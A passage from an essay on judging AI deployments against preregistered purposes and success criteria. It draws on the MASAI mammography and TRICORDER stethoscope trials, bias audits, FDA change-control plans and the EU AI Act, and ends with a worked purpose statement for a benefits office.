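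The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group. They justified this margin by the reading time AI would save. Their secondary hypothesis was that AI would lead to fewer interval cancers.

### Three reports

The researchers also set a safety limit. Once about 80,000 women had enrolled, they would check each group's cancer detection rate, and they could stop the trial if the AI group's rate was 3 per 1,000 women or lower. The AI group's rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. They published this check in 2023, the full detection figures in 2025 and the primary outcome in January 2026.

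| Report | Women analysed | Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

Without a registered primary outcome, the team could have called the trial a success in 2023. The AI group had needed 44% fewer readings and had 20% more cancers detected, though the difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group, and some of these would never have harmed anyone. Lång and colleagues called the method safe and said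 that clinics short of staff could consider using it, but added that its effect on interval cancers was still unknown.

Many Swedish regions had already started to introduce the method when Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported the final results.

### Is "12% fewer" true?

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI group met the criterion. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Since 18% is below the 20% margin, the researchers can say that AI-supported reading was not worse, by the definition they had set beforehand.

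With a margin of 15% instead of 20%, the trial's data would have been inconclusive. Someone free to set the margin after seeing the results could have chosen whether the trial succeeded. Lång and colleagues published the 20% margin in 2023, more than two years before the result, so readers can check that the team chose it in advance.

The trial recorded 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11 women out of nearly 106,000. That is a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish that AI caused it. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The effect may be real, but confirming a 12% reduction with 80% power would take a trial of roughly 1.2 million women.

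Many people still reported the reduction in interval cancers as a finding. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, put it in the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026), although further down it used the odd phrase "noninferior reduction". Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers without giving a confidence interval. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quoted the paper's warning that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Five days later, in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, Hall wrote of "significant decreases".

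Others kept to the criterion: HealthDay reported the result as non-inferior, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, described the 12% reduction as nonsignificant. Readers who doubt the headline can settle the matter by looking up the primary outcome, the margin and the interval, which they could not do for the 26 minutes a day that British officials said they saved with Copilot.

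The trial did find some statistically significant improvements. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. But sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. With the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the trial can't show how many of those needed treatment. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* overstated the findings by saying that AI had been shown to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer.

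### The stethoscope that doctors stopped using

The British trial, TRICORDER, tested a stethoscope that records the heart for 15 seconds and uses AI to look for signs of heart failure, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. When general practices in London began receiving it, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust wrote in *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London* that the trial would determine whether providing the device increases early diagnosis of heart failure.

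Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. The two main outcomes were the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all patients registered with a practice, and how many of those diagnoses came through a hospital admission rather than in the community. The researchers considered a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients clinically meaningful. (They called this a 22% increase, but it is 27%.) They would compare the groups by intention to treat, counting every practice given the stethoscopes in the stethoscope group, whether or not its doctors used them.

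Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. They had randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to carry on as usual. The rate of heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02. The second main outcome showed no difference either. The upper end of that interval is a 2% rise in diagnoses, far below what the researchers had hoped for, so the trial could rule out a moderate benefit, which the Washington body camera trial could not.

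The paper also reports a comparison more favorable to the device. Patients whom doctors had examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the control group (1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. The statistician Thomas Lumley explains the weakness of these figures in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). Doctors chose whom to examine, so this comparison was no longer randomized. A doctor is more likely to use a heart-failure detector when a patient seems to have heart failure, and statistical matching may not fully correct for that. The researchers also had usable records for only about half of the examined patients.

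### How people described the miss

The press had covered the trial five months earlier, after the researchers presented it at a cardiology congress in Madrid. *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* (Galvin, 2025) reported that patients examined with the device were more than twice as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis. It also reported that about two-thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure didn't have it, and that 70% of practices had stopped using the device regularly within a year. It did not mention the comparison between the randomised groups. According to Lumley, the trial had already finished by then, and only the analysis differed.

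The manufacturer was the least candid. Eko Health (2025) announced a "historic leap" in detecting heart disease when doctors used the stethoscope "as intended". In its release on the journal publication, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), the company repeated the gains among examined patients but omitted the missed outcome. It also said the findings had informed wider use of the device in South London, Sussex and Wales.

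The researchers' university was more open. Medcalf wrote in the third paragraph of *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the technology had not significantly increased heart failure diagnoses, "primarily because many physicians did not use the device consistently". In the trade press, Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) put "twice as likely" in its summary, while Hinze reported the null result in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

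Low use is a plausible explanation, since the 12,725 examinations can have covered at most 2% of the patients registered with those practices. Even a large benefit to the patients examined might barely affect the total. However, the researchers had planned for modest use. They chose their sample size assuming at least 60 examinations per practice per year, and the practices averaged about 130, although a few keen ones may have done many of these. The researchers may have set too high a target for a device that would reach so few patients.

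The result still counts as a failure despite the low use, because the trial tested whether *providing* the stethoscope increases diagnoses. A tool that doctors abandon because it adds steps to a busy clinic fails that test. Whether it helps the patients it is used on is a separate question that deserves its own randomised trial. Lumley could separate the two questions in a short blog post because the first was on record.

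The contrast between the congress and the journal also suggests that discipline in reporting comes more from researchers and journals than from preregistration. The team drew attention to the examined patients at the congress in August, then put the randomised comparison first in *The Lancet* in January. Lumley credits both the researchers and the journal for that order. The registration and the published plan had not prevented the earlier headlines.

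### An audit against a stated purpose

A stated purpose can also help outsiders test a system long after launch, even if nobody fixed a success criterion in advance. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted each patient's costs.

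The researchers compared about 6,000 Black patients with 43,500 White patients at one large teaching hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the hospital had spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing that gap would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

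The software worked when judged by cost but not when judged by need, and its stated purpose determined which test mattered. That purpose didn't specify how to measure need, so the researchers had to choose a measure afterwards. They used a count of chronic conditions and checked it against blood pressure readings and laboratory results. The hospital might have objected that such programmes are also supposed to save money. If the hospital had written down before launch that it would check whether equally ill patients got equal scores, it could have found the gap itself.

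The software's maker confirmed the problem in its own national data, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the gap by 84%. Such checks have become more common. The TRICORDER plan cites the audit and includes separate analyses by ethnicity. MASAI, however, collected no data on race or ethnicity. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools of this kind. Because the rule is about discrimination, a tool that served every group equally badly could satisfy it.

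### How many deployments are like these?

In all three cases the investigators had a comparison group, and one outcome clearly mattered more than the rest. They could measure that outcome from medical records that someone else kept for other reasons. The investigators in the two trials also had to answer to ethics committees and a leading journal. The audit had no registered criterion or random assignment, but its investigators had access to the hospital's data, which few outsiders get.

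Nobody has counted how many AI deployments meet these conditions, but even in medicine the number is small. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, searched the world literature up to April 2026 and found 31 randomised trials of AI in heart care. AI significantly improved the primary outcome in 22 trials and had no significant effect in the other nine, including TRICORDER. So researchers do publish failures, though the review can't show how many went unpublished. Most of the successes were on intermediate measures, such as the time taken to assess a scan, and the reviewers rated only seven of the 31 trials at low risk of bias.

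The benefits office could easily meet several of the conditions. It already records how long claimants wait, and it could give the assistant to half of its teams first and use the others as a comparison. It would still have no one who, like a journal editor, could insist that the waiting times come before the staff survey.

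## When may the purpose change, and can a general-purpose system have one?

The mammography software and the AI stethoscope each did one job throughout their trials. Many AI deployments change within that time. Providers replace models every few months, staff learn what a tool is good for by using it, and chatbots and agents end up doing work that nobody listed when the organisation bought them. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes this problem for medical regulators, who designed approval for a "frozen artifact" and now face systems that keep changing after release.

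A purpose fixed at launch may therefore be out of date within months. The benefits office might buy its assistant to summarise claims and later find that caseworkers mostly use it to write to claimants in plain language. The original statement could even do harm if managers pushed staff to produce summaries to meet a target when the letters were helping claimants more. Patton argues for developmental evaluation because of the same concern.

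### Register the use, not the model

A general-purpose model has no single purpose, but an organisation can have one for a particular use of it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. The hospital wants family doctors to get accurate letters sooner. It might promise that over the next year 90% of letters will go out within a day of discharge, up from 70%, without an increase in serious errors. This statement of purpose would still hold if other departments used the same model to plan rotas or translate leaflets.

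Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a more formal reason for tying claims to the deployment. They write a system's behaviour in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it, such as prompts, tools and the interface, and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. They imagine two clinical tools built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Because the tools share a model, no test of the model alone can tell them apart.

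The formula also means that the hospital has to keep track of changes to the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four set-ups and collected 180 transcripts. Instructions designed to help users check the answers raised one model's score on this measure to the maximum but did not change another's. A prompt that the hospital tested carefully may therefore stop working when the provider swaps the model.

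The purpose can stay the same when the hospital replaces the model, but the hospital should record the date of the change and report each version's results separately. Suppose it sends the same number of letters every month, and 95% are on time during the eight months it uses the first model, but only 80% are on time during the four months it uses the replacement. The average for the year is 90%, so the hospital meets its target even though the current system falls well short of it.

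Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest writing down a tool's purpose and expected contexts of use, including foreseeable variants, before evaluating it. In their example, a railway company limits an AI tool to ranking job applicants before interviews and supporting the staff who screen them. If managers later consulted the scores when choosing whom to promote, anyone who had read the document could see that this was a new use. Such a document doesn't set final metrics, so it can help prepare a preregistration but can't replace one. But Holmes and colleagues point out that an organisation can compare successive versions to see how its criteria have changed.

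### Assistants for the whole staff

This approach is hardest to apply when an employer gives everyone the same chat assistant, as the British government did with Copilot. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern. An employer can't write a statement for each of several hundred small tasks, many of which it will never hear about.

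The employer could treat the purchase as the use, and promise that staff with the assistant will spend less time on routine work than similar staff who get their licences later. That is testable, but the saving needed to cover the cost is small. Suppose a licence costs £20 a month and an hour of an official's time costs £25. The licence pays for itself if it saves 48 minutes a month, or a little over two minutes per working day. The lowest answer in the Whitehall survey was "none or less than 5 minutes", so a similar survey couldn't distinguish a licence that just pays for itself from one that saves no time. The employer would have to time the work properly or promise a much larger saving.

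Alternatively, the employer could admit that it doesn't yet know what the assistant is for. It would register a period of exploration with an end date, list the uses it will examine, and agree not to call the exploration a success merely because people found something to like. The end date is essential because without one the employer could keep exploring and never have to conclude that the deployment had failed.

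The employer could also wait until a use becomes important and register it then. Caseworkers in the benefits office could use a chat assistant freely for their own notes, but the office would need to register a statement once a team adopted it for a standard task or its output began to affect claims. Someone would have to check usage logs or ask staff to find such uses. By then the team would probably have had a good experience with the tool, so only results after registration should count, as after a pilot.

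Even an employer that did all this would leave out thousands of small private uses, whose combined benefit may be large. It would have only the overall figure for time saved to judge them by. If that figure showed no effect, the employer couldn't tell whether the assistant was useless or whether good and bad uses had cancelled out. For these uses the objection is largely right, and a purpose statement offers little beyond a check on whether the licences were worth buying.

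Agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, pose a further difficulty because their work can spread. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) notes that a financial firm can switch an agent network from one vendor's model to another's, rearrange the network, add users or expand its original scope. It recommends that the firm test, approve, document and version any material change. For a purpose statement, a change of vendor is a new version of the same use, but a wider scope may be a new use that needs its own criterion.

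### Amendment or redefinition?

A statement about a single use may still need to change, and four tests help to separate an amendment from goal redefinition:

- Did the deployer date the change?
- Did it give a reason?
- Did it make the change before seeing the relevant results?
- Does it still report the old criterion?

Medical researchers amend trial protocols under similar conditions. A 2020 trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in hospital patients with COVID-19, sponsored by the US government, passed all four tests. The researchers had planned to compare patients' condition on day 15. Evidence from outside the trial then suggested that the illness could last longer than they had assumed, so on 22 March the trial's statisticians proposed comparing time to recovery instead. At that point 72 patients had enrolled, but the statisticians did not know who had received the drug and had seen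 no outcome data. The published paper explained the change and also reported the original measure.

Deployers will find the third test harder because nobody hides the results from them. The managers of a benefits office, for example, may see waiting times on a dashboard every week. But the test covers only "relevant" data. If a new law changes the office's duties, and the managers amend the goal before they look at any waiting times, the amendment passes even if they already know how many caseworkers log in.

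If the office has already seen the waiting times, it can still change the assistant's purpose, but the new criterion should apply only to later results. Suppose the office promised to cut waits by 25% by December. In June it sees no improvement and decides the assistant is more useful for writing plain-language letters. It can register a new goal, such as more claimants returning complete forms, and start counting in July. In December it reports the change in waiting times alongside the first results on forms. It can't count forms returned in spring, because it already knew those results when it chose the measure.

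A date, a reason and a report on the old criterion expose substitution, while the third test mainly prevents false success. A change that fails only the third test can still be honest, as the attempt to extend the French camera experiment was.

A deployer could also easily pass the tests without being bound by any goal, by amending its goal every three months, before each set of results, and citing "evolving operational needs" every time. A good reason includes the fact the deployer learned and when it learned it. Readers can also count the amendments, and should trust the sixth goal less than the first.

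### Changes approved in advance

The FDA lets device makers get some changes approved before they make them. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain for AI software. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025.

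The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. For each change, it describes the test data, the statistical methods and the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the plan. If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If the version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

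The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from one is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which is illegal. Changing the plan usually requires a new authorisation. The FDA asks for a version number, a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a copy with the changes marked.

The makers of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and that the developers had to confirm it was not inferior to the original in subgroups of patients. They kept the patients in the final test separate from those used for retraining.

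Under these plans, a manufacturer can improve the model, but the law requires every planned change to keep the device within its intended use. A deployer could do the same. The benefits office could let its provider change the model and the prompts as often as it liked, provided each version passed a test of how accurately it summarised claims and the goal of shorter waits stayed fixed.

The plans do not fix a goal of that kind, because a device's intended use describes what it will be used for rather than what result it should achieve. A device can pass the accuracy test for every update without benefiting patients, for example if doctors do not use it.

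The method also depends on predicting changes. The FDA recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes, and nobody can describe next year's chatbot in that much detail. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists "unclear intended-use boundaries" among the risks the agency identified. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering testing the finished device against its intended use and then repeating tests after release. But the discussion paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria for a system with such varied outputs, which Lenz thinks should arguably have come first.

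FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion and changes no policy. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. It is therefore too early to know whether change plans can work for generative AI.

US banking regulators have no template for controlling changes to AI agents that assess credit. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) points out that they replaced their main guidance on financial models in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of its scope. The paper proposes keeping the model fixed and letting an agent revise only the instructions around it, with a gate that each revision must pass. In simulations, the gate admitted at most four revisions per run, compared with up to 13 without it. The gate was selective, but a bank would still have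 to decide what the agent was meant to achieve.

### What European law does about a new purpose

The EU's AI Act has its own version of the change plan. If a provider describes future changes when it first has a high-risk system assessed, it can make them later without a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be.

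Article 25 is the main rule on changes of purpose. Under it, a deployer takes on the provider's legal duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that uses Copilot.

If the benefits office bought a chat assistant for general office work and then began using it to decide who is eligible for benefits, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment that the Act requires. The original provider would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. These duties begin in December 2027 for uses like this one.

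Article 25 gives deployers a strong reason to notice when staff find new uses for a tool. It may also give them a reason to describe the original use vaguely, so that nobody can tell when it changed. Since "intended purpose" in the Act means a use, Article 25 does not cover most changes of goal. The benefits office could change its goal from shorter waits to happier caseworkers, and Article 25 would not apply because the assistant would still be summarising claims.

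### Documents that change with the system

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers revise throughout a system's life. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for doing what its designers want, and the choice of reward can have effects that nobody predicted. The paper also recommends these reports for other systems that developers update after launch, including chatbots. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) calls the reports "design receipts".

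A Reward Report has six sections, which cover basic details, what the system optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how its designers tested it, and how they will maintain it. The last section sets a schedule for reviews and lists the events that would force an earlier one, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. It also contains a changelog in which the designers record each update, its date and the reason for it. Writing a report for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from its users' feedback, raised the question of which outputs, if any, would make the company take it offline.

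A changelog like this meets the requirements to date and explain each change, but it doesn't ensure that the change comes before the results. Gilbert and colleagues want to "dissolve the distinction" between specifying a system beforehand and evaluating it afterwards. That suits designers, who learn from each version, but anyone checking whether a deployer kept its promise needs the distinction. A deployer could document the design in a Reward Report and keep the success criterion in a separate, locked record.

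One of the creators of Reward Reports later co-wrote *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023), which adds that the reports fall short of tracking performance on key metrics over time. Without those figures, a reader could see that the goal changed in June but not how the system had been doing on the old goal in May. The paper suggests feeding users' comments into the reports and scoring them on standard metrics. It also warns that environmental impact statements, which were meant to hold projects to account, often turned into justifications for them. A changelog could likewise become a way to justify changes to a system's goal.

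### A goal that was met and abandoned

England's exam grades in 2020 show the danger of holding to a goal too firmly. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades as similar as possible to previous years'. Teachers submitted a grade and a rank for each student in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm took a school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. For very small classes, it relied mostly or entirely on the teachers' grades.

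The algorithm largely met its brief. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 28%, whereas the teachers' grades would have raised it to about 38%. But the algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. An outstanding student could lose a top grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly. Private schools benefited because they had more of the very small classes. After protests, the government let students keep their teachers' grade wherever it was higher, four days after the A-level results came out.

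Registering the goal would not have prevented this, because the real goal was already public. The brief protected fairness between one year's students and the next, but set no limit on unfairness to individuals. A second criterion might have set one, such as a maximum share of students whose grade the algorithm was likely to get wrong. Ofqual could have estimated that share by running the algorithm on 2019 data and comparing its grades with the real ones. It ran tests of this kind, but published the full details only on results day, when students could no longer influence the design.

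The reversal fails the third test, since the government acted after seeing the results. The government was still right to act, because the tests govern what a deployer may claim and don't oblige anyone to continue a harmful policy. The algorithm broadly met its goal, but the goal was inadequate. If ministers had said that the algorithm was never meant to hold down grades, that would have been goal redefinition.

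### A use that changed without a statement

American courts and prisons use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its use changed even though its stated purpose did not. Its creators built it to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole, but judges also began to see its scores in the reports they read before sentencing.

In a 2013 case in Wisconsin, the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in a county jail for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw that a computer program had scored the man as high risk and sent him to state prison for two years. On appeal, Tim Brennan, one of the program's creators, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that term without the score.

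In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor in whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required several warnings to accompany the scores, including one that COMPAS was developed for corrections officials rather than for sentencing. Judges could therefore read the original purpose next to the score, but the warning did not stop the new use.

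The two uses need different criteria. A score that helps a probation officer choose a treatment programme succeeds if people in the right programmes reoffend less. Lower reoffending is little evidence that a judge who reads the same score passes fairer sentences. Judges could start using the scores without anyone needing to amend a statement, so none of the four tests would have detected the change. A court system could have detected it by regularly asking the people who received the scores what they used them for.

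## What would a usable statement contain, and who would enforce it?

A judge who reads the warning beside a COMPAS score learns whom its creators built it for, but not whether it makes sentences fairer. To find out, a court system would have to choose a measure and start recording it before judges saw the first score. A deployer makes that choice in its purpose statement. The statement is usable if a stranger can read it a year after launch and, from the figures, reach the same conclusion as the people who wrote it. Twelve fields should be enough for a statement to meet that test.

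### The fields

The deployer starts with the problem and the people who have it, who are often not the tool's users. Holmes and colleagues suggest gathering concerns from everyone with a stake, including people who could lose out from the choice of criteria, and turning each concern into something an evaluator can observe. In their railway example, a manager's worry that the hiring tool creates rework becomes a question about productivity. They do this before anyone picks a metric. A benefits office that started with its existing dashboard might never consult claimants.

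The statement should also name a comparator. Many deployers compare the months before and after launch. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) warn that results may already have been improving. Suppose the median wait fell from 32 days to 28 and then to 24 in the years before launch. It might have reached 20 without the assistant, in which case a fall to 19 would mean the assistant cut the wait by one day rather than five. Random assignment avoids this problem. An office that can't assign the tool at random should record the earlier trend and say how it will project that trend forward.

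The office then names one primary measure. Wilder and Zhou observe that AI researchers often use whatever a digital platform already records, such as how much people engage with health messages, and they ask for evidence that such figures reflect people's welfare. For the benefits office, one such figure would be the number of summaries drafted.

The threshold should be the smallest gain that would make the deployment worth having, and the office should explain why it chose that figure. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, applies such a threshold strictly by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach it. Under that rule, a measured saving of 5.4 days with an interval from 4.6 to 6.2 would miss a five-day threshold. An office can reasonably require only that the estimate reach five days, but it has to choose its rule before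 it knows the estimate.

Harm limits set the most harm the office will accept in return for the gain. Each limit is a non-inferiority margin, like the 20% in the Swedish mammography trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also recommends registering the rate of harm a test should be able to detect. An office that checks 300 decisions and finds no disastrous mistake can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100.

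The date of judgement stops the office from waiting for a good month to evaluate the system. The data field lists what the office will record from the first day and who outside the team can see the records. Outside access matters because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the operator of a system usually holds the best evidence about it and also decides how to define and count events. The version field identifies the model, prompts and settings at launch.

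The statement also includes a rule for later changes, based on the four tests for a fair amendment. Finally, the office states what will happen if the deployment fails and if the result is inconclusive. By default, the contract should end unless whoever controls the budget publishes a reason for renewing it. This is better than automatic cancellation, which would be too rigid.

### Making the measure exact

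Two honest analysts could calculate different figures for "median wait" from the same records. One might leave out claimants who gave up, while the other might count only the claims for which a caseworker opened the summary.

Medical statisticians avoid this by defining an estimand, a precise description of the effect they want to estimate. International guidelines for drug trials formalised the idea in November 2019. As *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* explains, an estimand usually has five parts, which the benefits office could fill in as follows:

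- **Population:** everyone who submits a complete claim during the year
- **Treatment:** a decision by a team that has the assistant, compared with one by a team that does not
- **Variable:** the number of days from complete claim to decision
- **Summary:** the difference between the two groups' median waits
- **Intervening events:** how to treat things that happen along the way and change what the wait means

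Statisticians call these "intercurrent events". *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of a trial of a pain treatment in which some patients take extra painkillers. Their pain scores then partly reflect the extra painkillers. The researchers could use the scores anyway, estimate what they would have been without the extra painkillers, or give those patients the worst possible score. Each choice answers a different question about the treatment.

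A model update is an intervening event in an AI deployment. Suppose the provider replaces the assistant's model in July. Under a "treatment policy" strategy, the office ignores the update and counts every claim, which measures what claimants get from a service that the provider keeps changing. Under a "while on treatment" strategy, it counts only the claims decided before July, so it evaluates a model it no longer uses. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, it estimates what the waits would have been without the update, which requires guesswork about the second half of the year.

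*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) objects that some of these strategies describe unrealistic treatments, such as taking a drug continuously regardless of side effects. An assistant that stays the same all year is similarly unrealistic if the provider updates every customer's model at once. The treatment policy strategy is therefore the best choice for the main verdict, with figures also reported separately for each version.

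The two remaining strategies suit other events. A "composite" strategy makes the event part of the outcome, which works well for claimants who withdraw. The office can count their waits as longer than any completed one, so it can't shorten the median by pushing people to withdraw. A "principal stratum" strategy measures the effect only in a subgroup, such as caseworkers who would use the assistant whenever they had it. Enthusiasts for a tool often want to know this effect, but nobody can tell which caseworkers in the other teams would have used the assistant.

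The comparison teams may also use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use in the comparison group among the threats to such trials, along with model updates during the study, and recommends fixing the model version where possible. The office could ask its provider to do this, and could survey the comparison teams anonymously about their use of private chatbots.

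If whole teams receive the assistant, the office also has to decide how to weight individual claims and teams. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, an extension for trials that assign groups rather than individuals, requires researchers to specify this weighting. A city team may decide 5,000 claims a year and a rural team 200. Since the purpose concerns claimants, every claim should count equally.

Medicine itself has not fully adopted estimands. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a proposal to include them in the main reporting standard for trials did not reach consensus. A deployer does not need the vocabulary if it answers the five questions.

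### The benefits office fills in the form

Suppose the office has 200 teams across the country, a median wait of 24 days and an error rate of 4%. Its statement might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Claimants wait too long for a decision |
| People affected | Everyone who submits a complete claim |
| Comparator | 100 teams without the assistant, picked at random |
| Primary measure | Median days from complete claim to decision; withdrawn claims count as the longest waits |
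| Threshold | A fall from 24 days to 19 or fewer; if the other teams' median moves, at least 5 days below it |
| Harm limit | Wrong decisions to rise by no more than 1 percentage point, with the whole 95% confidence interval below that limit |
| Date of judgement | 31 March 2028, for claims completed in 2027 |
| Data from the start | All claim dates, use of the summaries, and a random sample of decisions for independent review |
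| System version | Model, prompts and settings at launch, with the date of every update; all versions count |
| Amendments | Dated and explained, with the old version public; new criteria apply only to later claims |
| If it fails | The contract ends in June 2028 unless the budget holder publishes a reason to renew it |
| If it is inconclusive | No more teams get the assistant, and the office repeats the test once, on six months of new claims |

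The harm limit determines how large the evaluation has to be. Reviewers who don't know which teams had the assistant would decide a sample of claims again and count the mistakes. If the error rate is *p* and they check *n* decisions in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The one-point limit has to be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors wide. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 1.28 gives a harmless assistant a 90% chance of passing. Solving for *n* gives:

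n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 8,100 decisions per group

A limit of two points would require about 2,000 decisions per group, while a limit of half a point would require about 32,000.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but some teams make more mistakes than others. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if teams don't differ. With a correlation of 0.005 and 100 teams in each group, the reviewers would have to check about 13,500 decisions per group to learn as much as they would from 8,100 independent ones. If each check takes 15 minutes, the 27,000 checks for both groups would keep about four people busy for a year.

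The next table gives the verdicts for three possible results, with the teams that have the assistant first in each pair.

| Median wait | Wrong decisions | Difference in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 24 days | 4.1% and 4.0% | +0.1 (−0.5 to +0.7) | Success |
| 18 and 24 days | 4.6% and 4.0% | +0.6 (0.0 to +1.2) | Inconclusive: waits met, safety not shown |
| 21 and 24 days | 3.9% and 4.0% | −0.1 (−0.7 to +0.5) | Goal missed |

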